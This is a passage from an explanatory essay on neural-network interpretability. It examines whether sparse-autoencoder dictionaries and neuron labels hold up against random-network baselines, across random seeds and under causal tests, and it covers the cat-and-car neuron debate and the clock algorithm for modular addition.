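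In GPT-2, Hu and colleagues also found that the space occupied by one run's unstable latents was a good guide to the space occupied by another's. But by their measure, that space had about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer, so some overlap is unsurprising. They say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises from a shared space. For the ones that do, a label on a single latent describes something that depends on the random seed, and Hu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the stable explanation may lie in the shared space.

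Researchers can make dictionaries more stable, but usually with a trade-off. Older autoencoders with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents in the same tests, but they reconstructed 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar number of active latents. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8%.

### Sensible labels for random networks

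Stability across seeds still doesn't show that the network learned anything. To show that, researchers need a *null model*, a comparison system in which the claimed structure should be absent. The random DNA that Sean Eddy wanted to run through ENCODE's measurements is one example, and an interpretability researcher can make another in seconds by replacing a network's weights with random numbers.

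*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of those models. Another language model wrote a label for each latent in a sample, then used the label to judge which words in a passage should activate that latent. In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, especially in the larger models.

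The result is less surprising given that a random network turns each word into much the same arbitrary vector every time the word appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that is active on "dashboard", and the label "dashboard" will be accurate. In a control version that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the labels scored little better than chance.

A simple count of the different words each latent responded to did separate the trained models from the random ones. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they tracked ideas. In the random models, most latents continued to respond to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries for trained models may well contain learned features, but that a high average score for labels doesn't show this.

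Stability across seeds is a better test than label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, very few latents reappeared across seeds, but the labels could still score highly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because they ran a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The 2025 paper deliberately produces a similar result, using 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some combinations of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of P < 0.05.

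The correction that geneticists use would remove those correlations. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the reviews better than chance, which is harder to dismiss as luck. The random network had not learned to represent film quality, but its activations still depended on the words in the review, and words like "awful" tend to indicate a negative review.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats what statisticians call *non-identifiability* as a more basic problem. It arises when several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well, as "car" and "blue square" do for the activations (1, 1). Comparisons with random networks don't solve it, because a trained network could pass them all and still have a dictionary full of entries like "blue square". The paper recommends stating in advance which questions an explanation should answer, and using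 more targeted interventions to rule out rival explanations.

### Features that curve

A dictionary can be stable and better than chance, and still be wrong about the shape of features. The months of the year are a standard example. Several groups have found that language models represent them on a loop. If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between January and March is 0.87 from the centre in the direction of February, which is close enough to February to make sense. The point halfway between January and July is the centre, which isn't near any month.

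*The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests whether such curves affect a network's behavior. The researchers trained a small model to predict the next picture of a car rolling around a valley. When they plotted the activations for different positions of the car, the points formed a curve. Moving the activations along the curve made the predicted car roll smoothly up and down the hill. Moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture or made the car jump elsewhere.

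A sparse autoencoder represents a curve by placing many dictionary entries along it. On the circle of months, a point halfway between two entries at right angles incurs a sparsity penalty of 1.41, but only 1 if it has its own entry, so a large dictionary will tend to have a separate entry for every month. Each label could be correct, but none would show that December comes before January.

Goodfire gives a messier case from a real language model, in which words lie along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" to poor ones such as "wire". Reconstructing the curve took 23 latents, whose labels included "Words beginning with 'Hor'", "Geometry descriptions involving triangle sides and right triangles" and one about legal petitioners. A reader would not guess from those labels that the latents had anything to do with rhyme.

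The evidence calls for some caution because the valley model is tiny, Goodfire chose the rhyming example, and the company is developing its own methods for finding curves. Goodfire also agrees that sparse autoencoders are valuable for breaking a model down on a large scale. A curve is consistent with the idea that directions add up, because every point on a circle is a sum of two directions. The disagreement is about whether a list of directions describes the circle well.

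### Putting the guesses to the test

A defender of cataloguing can accept most of this. Every instrument rests on assumptions, and Kenneth Waters allowed for that when he called exploratory experiments theory-informed. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that the choices behind a measurement in interpretability are part of the evidence. On this view, an autoencoder's assumptions are a problem only if nobody can check whether they are true.

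Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to make the tools' assumptions testable. They first suppose that the assumptions hold exactly, so that a network has a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, each with its own direction, and every activation is a sum of a few atoms. They then work out what dictionaries should look like. Someone who passes a tree on a pavement every day might be tempted to coin a word for "pavement-tree", but separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would serve them better in the long run, because they could also describe a tree in a field. Peng and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries. If the number of active latents suits the network, even a dictionary that is much too small should contain the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones.

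This led to three predictions, which they tested on two *embedding models*, networks that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would reappear in every larger one, and about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries did. The second was that dictionaries trained on different texts would overlap. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for an older method that doesn't rely on sparsity.

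The third prediction, contrary to the usual view of splitting, was that broad latents that disappear as a dictionary grows would return when it grows further. The table tracks one model's latent for words beginning with "a" and shows the share of words with each opening that activated it.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
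| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the broad latent. In the last row, the broad latent had recovered, and the narrow ones were still there. Peng and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to too strict a limit on active latents. The dip disappeared when they raised *k* for the smaller dictionaries to match the largest, just as the pressure for a "blue square" entry disappears when *k* rises from 1 to 2.

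They also point out that features that are often active together can trace out a curve even if each has its own straight direction. They recovered curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents.

These results are the best evidence so far that dictionaries contain something other than artefacts of training, but they have gaps. The first two predictions are only that "many" latents will match. If the frequency of features falls off as a power law with an exponent of 1.5, the number of atoms that the theory guarantees grows as the cube root of the dictionary's size, which for 4,096 latents is 16 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues found nearly 3,000 matches, but far fewer would hardly have counted against the theory. Their threshold for a match, a similarity of 0.7, is also loose. The diagonal entry in the two-neuron example has a similarity of 0.707 to each axis, so "blue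 square" would count as a match for "blue". However, their figures were only slightly lower, at 60% and 66%, when they compared which texts activate the latents.

The third prediction was riskier, so its success is more impressive. That success also conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' conclusion that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity isn't enough to fix absorption. They studied the internal layers of language models, where most feature catalogues come from, and Peng and colleagues have not yet run their tests on those layers.

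Cataloguers could report how often each latent reappears across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents that reappeared most across several runs into a new dictionary. After brief extra training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. Readers of existing catalogues often can't check whether a latent reappears at all. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so readers can't tell from the release whether another seed would have produced the "dashboard" latent.

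## Do the labels say what the neurons and features do?

Language models wrote both labels for the "dashboard" latent from the text that activates it, and they labelled most entries in the large catalogues in much the same way. The problem of random seeds doesn't apply to neurons, because they are part of the network itself, but their labels can be just as wrong as a latent's.

### How GPT-4 labelled 307,200 neurons

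In 2023 OpenAI's researchers worked out a procedure for labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and many later projects have used some version of it:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and keep the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 some of those passages, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
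3. Give GPT-4 the description and some new passages, this time without the activations, and ask it to guess how active the neuron is on each token.
4. Compare the guesses with the real activations. The score is essentially the correlation between them, so it is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Step 3 partly answers Popper's complaint about Adler because it can show that a label is wrong, and it showed that most of the labels were.

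A high score can still be misleading. Take an invented neuron that fires on 1,000 passages out of 100,000:

| Passages | Number | Neuron's activation | Prediction from the label "tax law" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About tax law | 300 | 8 | 8 |
| About football | 700 | 2 | 0 |
| About anything else | 99,000 | 0 | 0 |

The top 20 passages are all about tax law, so GPT-4 would sensibly write "tax law", but that label covers only 30% of the passages on which the neuron fires. If the scoring uses five top passages and five random ones, there is a 97% chance that none of the random ones is about football, in which case the label gets a perfect score. Scoring it on all 100,000 passages hardly helps, because the correlation is still 0.93. Each tax law passage, with an activation of 8, affects the correlation far more than a football passage, with an activation of 2.

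The label leaves out football, but that may not matter. If an activation of 2 has no effect on later layers, "tax law" is a good description of what the neuron contributes. If it does affect them, anyone who switches the neuron off to study tax law will also change what the network writes about football. The top passages can't show whether an activation of 2 affects later layers.

OpenAI's results also depended on the choice of passages. On a mixture of top and random passages, about 1.7% of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7, which means that the guesses accounted for roughly half the variance in activation. The share fell to about 0.2% on random passages alone.

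### The same neuron on different text

If a collection of text contained no tax law, the invented neuron's top 20 passages would all be about football. GPT-4 would label the neuron "football", which would be accurate for that collection.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) ran several collections of text through the language model BERT and read the sentences that activated each neuron most. One collection would suggest a clear theme for a neuron, and another would suggest a different theme for the same neuron. Directions that combine several neurons had the same problem, so latents may have it too. Part of the explanation was that ordinary collections of text cover only a small part of the English that people could write.

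*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's highest-scoring labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even these had high error rates when the test required a neuron to activate on every input that fit its label and on no others. Intervening on the neurons also had little or no effect on how the network handled the concepts in their labels.

The all-and-only test is strict, and "tax law" would fail it because of the 700 football passages. The causal result is also open to more than one reading, since changing one neuron may do very little if twenty help to represent the concept, and other parts of the network can compensate. But a reader who sees a label with a score of 0.9 will probably assume that the network handles the concept through that neuron, and the experiments did not support that for these neurons.

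### The cat-and-car neuron

Interpretability researchers have argued most about a human-written label, the one for neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cats and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues had ruled out that it was responding to a shape cats and cars share, because the images they generated by computer to activate it strongly showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

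The example also came to illustrate superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* introduced the idea to general readers by describing this neuron and then explaining how a network might represent more concepts than it has neurons. The 2020 essay had introduced superposition with a different observation, a car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. But superposition would also explain the neuron for cats and cars. If a network packs unrelated things together whenever it runs short of neurons, we would expect to find such a neuron and have no reason to keep asking what cats and cars have in common.

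In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew much of what he had helped to write in 2020. He now works at Goodfire, the company that published the work on curved features. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes from the essay, Cammarata says he opened the neuron's grid of images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and spent a few seconds wondering what single thing it might show. He saw a V, which is the shape of both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car from an angle.

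Anyone looking for a V in a picture can find one, so it matters what else the new label explains. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames, and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction. The cat-and-car label gave no reason to expect any of these responses.

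Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists two images that don't activate the neuron, a snail's shell and a dobermann's face. The new label predicts the result for the snail's shell. The dobermann result is harder to judge because breeders describe the dog's head as a blunt wedge, which could count as a V.

Plain drawings of Vs at many angles would be a cleaner test, like the artificial curves that Olah and colleagues used on their curve detectors. If a bare V activates the neuron as strongly as a cat does, the neuron detects only the shape. I doubt this, because whiskers would not affect a neuron that detected only the shape. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. This claim is more modest than "it's a V-shape neuron" and seems easier to defend.

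Cammarata also takes back the 2020 account of the car feature and the dog neurons, and this retraction matters more for superposition. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, a later neuron recovered the car. Without a step like that, spreading the car over the dog neurons doesn't store it usefully. Cammarata says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. He thinks the network was generalising in an ordinary way. Elsewhere in the essay, he describes more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which could explain why a car detector would feed a dog detector.

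If he is right, the original example of superposition no longer counts as one. That wouldn't settle how often features overlap in language models, which researchers have studied using other evidence.

### Six years of looking at the same pictures

The images for neuron 4e:55 had been public on their own page in OpenAI's Microscope since 2020. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

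He had a new question about the neuron but no new data. When he is stuck, he asks how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. Nobody had shown that the network divides up photographs the way people do. "Cats and cars" was a natural label because people tend to name the objects in photographs, and InceptionV1's training categories were mostly objects too.

This counts against the idea that a catalogue will yield an explanation once it is large enough. More top images of cats and cars would only have made the old label look better supported. The theory of superposition probably also made the label harder to correct, because it gave people a respectable reason to stop looking for a common property.

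The catalogue was still useful. Like Semmelweis's death rates, the images had been collected before anyone thought of the hypothesis they were relevant to, so Cammarata could check his guess immediately. But it would be unwise to conclude much from one neuron. For each neuron that has a simple description, there may be another that people have studied for just as long because it doesn't have one.

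### How one meaning grows into several

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation* in place of superposition. He says a neuron sprouts offshoots as it develops during training, like a tree branch. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated and call it polysemantic. The idea first appeared in a subsection of a paper on multimodal neurons that Cammarata worked on in 2021, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

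If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated things because they seldom occur together, whereas if recursive generalisation is right, it should draw coarser distinctions. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has several neurons for particular kinds.

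He thinks the original network's last layers were hard to interpret because of its architecture and weak tools for examining it. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. After making some standard changes to the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also retrained the original architecture, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and found that they were spreading into neighbouring territory.

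Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because the observer has missed what those things have in common. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both. His software listed several unrelated functions for another neuron, which responds to the Titanic. Often that neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the software couldn't show this because it only analyzed the text before each token.

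My difficulty with recursive generalisation is that short chains of association can link almost anything. Cats are related to jaguars, and Jaguar is a make of car, so cats can be linked to cars. Watching the network during training is a good safeguard because it can show whether the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". A chain constructed after training is much weaker evidence.

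Even if the chain is real and explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, the label "iy" would not predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself". A useful label therefore has to list each kind of text that activates the neuron.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata started OpenAI's labelling project in 2023, and his essay compares the project's 1.7% with much higher figures from his new audits. He recalls that in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

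| Audit | Network | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | neurons whose GPT-4 label scored above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | preliminary audits | poles with one main job | roughly 90% |
| | | | poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
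| | | | poles not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

People quickly compared the 1.7% with the 90%, and thezvi pointed out that they aren't directly comparable. One reason is that the networks differ. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, is a much larger and more recent open model. Hindustan Times's audit of GPT-2 XL removes that difference and still gives about 70%. The sample of 500 random neurons is also large enough, with a sampling margin of error of only about four percentage points either way.

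The 2023 and 2026 audits are hard to compare, mainly because they counted different things. In 2023, a neuron passed if GPT-4's label for it could be used to predict its activation on each token to a fixed standard. In 2026, a neuron passed if it appeared to have one main function. A neuron that responds to a particular kind of sarcasm might pass the 2026 test but fail the 2023 one, either because GPT-4 labelled it poorly or because GPT-4 couldn't predict its activations from a good label. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both better tools and a different test, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

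The Qwen figure also counts *poles*, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activation range. A neuron in this kind of model can activate strongly in either direction, and the audit counts each end separately. That is reasonable if later layers use the two ends differently, but it raises the percentage. If 90% of poles had one job, and the two ends of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one job at each end, and some of those would have unrelated jobs at the two ends.

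Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around him, and the Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he looked more closely at some sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. He says he gave a number partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

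### Labels that have to predict something

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author and is much closer to a test. The team studied another of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and first measured how much the weak activations matter. On each run they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, counting only neurons in the blocks that the model switches on selectively, and the average error in predicting the next token rose by 2.9%. That supports the habit of judging neurons by their strongest activations, at least on average, but a weak activation could still matter a great deal in rare passages.

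Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's firings into *modes*, each with its own computational role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode that someone reading the top 20 passages could easily miss.

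They labeled the neurons using AI agents that run experiments, whereas OpenAI had asked GPT-4 to describe a fixed set of passages. They then tested the labels in several ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison. A passage about Utah would be a harder test of the label "Colorado" than a passage about soup. The 95% figure also overstates how reliable the model's positive answers are for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 passage in 1,000, and the model is wrong on 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so only about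 2% of its flags would be right.

The simulation test is harder to pass. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values a model had guessed from the neuron's description. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If switching off the neuron did 10 units of damage, and 8 of those could be undone in the best case, the guesses would undo nearly 6. Unlike OpenAI's correlation score, this test gives more weight to errors in activations that the rest of the network depends on.

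In the last test, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Chang and Tsao similarly made new faces to test what a face cell responds to. Good results on this test confirm that a label describes what activates a neuron most strongly, but they provide little evidence that it covers everything the neuron responds to. An agent with the label "tax law" could write a paragraph of pure tax law that activated the invented neuron more strongly than any earlier text, without finding out that the neuron also responds to football.

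Testing only strong activations doesn't fully justify a label like that. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The invented neuron fires on only 1% of passages, so all 700 football passages would be in the top 3% of its activations.

These results still depend on which text was used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and suggested trying the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. Bolukbasi raised the same concern, and it matters because people most want to understand a model when it meets something unfamiliar. As a simple baseline, testingthewaters proposed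 that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda thought Cammarata's essay was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several examples still looked polysemantic to him. An auditor could describe "do it yourself" and "iy", for example, as one meaning with an offshoot or as two meanings with a shared history, and the audit's percentage depends on that choice.

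Cammarata argues in the essay that the count doesn't matter very much. "I don't think much in interpretability hangs on that question," he writes about where to set the threshold for one thing. He cares more about why things share a neuron. If the reason is usually intelligible, researchers can study neurons directly, whether a particular one has one meaning or three related ones. I think he is right, but this makes the 90% figure, which is what most people repeated, less important.

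A looser standard also makes it easier to find a common property where there isn't one. Researchers could measure how much easier by mixing the top images of two unrelated neurons and asking the same auditor what the images have in common. If the auditor often gave a good answer for the mixtures, the figures for real neurons would be too high.

Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's article, reports that he regarded the essay as little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Potts co-wrote the 2023 evaluation in which OpenAI's most confident labels did so badly. The companion paper, published three weeks after his remark, answers part of his criticism by measuring how well descriptions predict and replace activations, but its tests cover one model and come from the company that made the original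 claim.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This gives Cammarata's claim some support, but it is a narrower finding, since a neuron could add one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another without ever adding both at once.

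One neuron in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", a word that the neuron's automatic label doesn't include. A cataloguer who read only the prompts would give this neuron two unrelated meanings, although its effect on the output suggests a single one.

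## How does a list of parts become an explanation?

If every neuron in InceptionV1 had a correct label, a reader would know that one neuron responds to wheels and another to cars, but not how the network recognises a car or whether the wheel neuron plays a part. Hu and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers tend to conflate after finding something interpretable. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a catalogue entry provides little of it.

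| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a typical catalogue entry offers |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A label or probe that predicts activations on new inputs | Top passages and a label, often untested |
| The network uses it | A change in later activations or the output when someone removes or alters it | At most, a list of output words that the part directly raises or lowers |
| The part has a particular role | An intervention on which rival accounts of the role disagree | A guess, if the label suggests one |
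| The roles fit together in a particular way | Interventions on several parts, or on the connections between them | Nothing |
| The arrangement persists | The same tests on other inputs, training runs and models | Nothing |

Researchers don't have to work through these claims in order. Hu and colleagues expect them to return to earlier claims, because learning how the parts fit together may reveal that they picked the wrong parts.

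Showing that a network uses a part doesn't show what role the part plays. In the simplified car circuit from the first section, forcing the wheel neuron to 0 switches off the car neuron, so the network uses the wheel neuron. But the car neuron might copy the wheel neuron, or it might need wheels and windows together. To find out, a researcher can show the network an empty meadow and force the wheel neuron to 1. The car neuron would switch on if it copies the wheel neuron, but would stay at 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if it needs both. A photograph of a bicycle, which has wheels but no windows, would also answer the question, but in a large network researchers often can't find an input that isolates one part.

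Hu and colleagues give an example from mice of how the roles of different parts fit together. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its frontal cortex are active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can therefore hold the plan and restore the other. Nobody could have learned this from a list of neurons that are active before a movement.

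### Information that a network doesn't use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses the information that a probe can find in it. They trained probes on its last layer for six grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb and whether it begins a phrase. To erase each property, they found the directions that a probe relied on, removed them from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat a constant guess. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

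Before any erasing, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut this to 12%, and erasing the grammatical links between words cut it to 7%. Those two erasures took so many directions that removing the same number at random also did a lot of damage, leaving 56% and 12%. The table shows the other four properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of a constant guess | Word prediction after erasing it | Word prediction after random removal |
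|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but BERT predicted words just as well with that information erased. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property affected BERT's predictions, although six is a small sample.

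This was an easy test for BERT, because the word it had to predict was in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT predicted it correctly 58% of the time, and erasing information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. They suggest that earlier layers may already have used this information, so their experiment shows only that the last layer makes little use of it.

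The erasing method was also too destructive. It removed 264 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations at this layer to erase the broad part of speech. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated that part of the experiment with two methods that needed to remove only 12, one for each class of word. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 87% with one method and 90% with the other, instead of 62%. Removing 12 random directions lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so BERT does use parts of speech, but much less than the original figure suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data for retesting phrase boundaries, but that result is probably safe, since erasing too much should make a property look more important than it is.

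A network can store information it has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time (chance was 50%), about as well as it could with models trained on mixed tenses. Most of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 61% to 63%, still above chance.

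Ravichander and colleagues then removed any remaining connection between the property and the task. They trained a model to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random further along in half of them. The "c" was noise, but a probe could still detect it in the model's representation with accuracy well above chance. Models with smaller representations kept less of this information.

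A sparse autoencoder trained on any of these models might well have an accurately labelled latent for past tense, whether or not the model uses tense. Likewise, a probe would find the car in the toy layer of two dog neurons even if no later neuron used it.

### Curve detectors, labelled and then rebuilt

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 began as catalogue entries. Olah and colleagues looked at the images that activated a group of neurons, saw curves at different angles, and labelled the neurons curve detectors. They did not need a hypothesis about curves to collect the images, but the label was itself a hypothesis that could be wrong.

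The case for curve detectors in *Zoom In* covers most of the claims in the first table. Tests with artificial curves showed that the information is present and that the label predicts activations on new images. When the researchers rotated a curve, each detector's activation fell as the activation of the detector for the next angle rose, as expected if the detectors together cover all angles.

Olah and colleagues examined the weights to work out the detectors' role. A curve detector receives positive weights from earlier neurons that detect smaller curves at a matching angle, and negative weights from those that detect curves facing the opposite way. This pattern of weights rotates with the angle of the curve each detector responds to. Later neurons use the detectors' output to detect circles, spirals and other rounded shapes.

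Setting the weights by hand was the hardest test, because a replica built on a mistaken idea of the detector's inputs would respond to the wrong things. Even so, a working replica only shows that the proposed arrangement can detect curves. The argument that InceptionV1 detects them this way depends on the match with the network's actual weights.

Olah and colleagues also found similar curve detectors in several other vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, which supports the claim that the arrangement persists, though they described this evidence as anecdotal. Gorton later showed that the set of detectors was incomplete. Curves are also only an early step in recognising a photograph, and nobody has traced the whole route from curves to the answer "dog" in comparable detail.

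### Addition on a clock

Researchers have come closer to explaining a whole network when it does only one thing. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, and much later it suddenly began to get the other pairs right.

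The research began with exploration. Plots of the network's weights and activations showed that many of them rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. These waves led to the hypothesis that the network used an algorithm based on trigonometry.

The algorithm arranges the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and the network represents it by the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Multiplying the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ gives the position of their sum:

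$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because counting past 112 on the circle leads back to 0.

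With $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and the answer next to it scores 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

This account makes several predictions that could have failed. When Nanda and colleagues removed one of the five waves from the network's output scores, the network performed much worse. When they removed everything except the five waves, it performed better. They also used the waves to study training, and found that the trigonometric circuit was forming gradually alongside the memorised answers while the network was still getting new pairs wrong. They could not have measured this progress without first knowing which waves to look for.

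This network would have been hard to describe with a conventional catalogue. A neuron tuned to the wave with $k = 14$ peaks about every eight numbers, perhaps near 3, 11, 19 and 27. Someone who listed its top inputs would probably write down those numbers and call the neuron polysemantic. The list would be accurate, but describing the neuron as a wave is shorter and also lets us predict that it will respond to 35.

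Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then found that some networks add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they describe networks that also place the numbers around circles but add the coordinates instead of multiplying them. This gives a point midway between $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(wa) + \cos(wb) = 2\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

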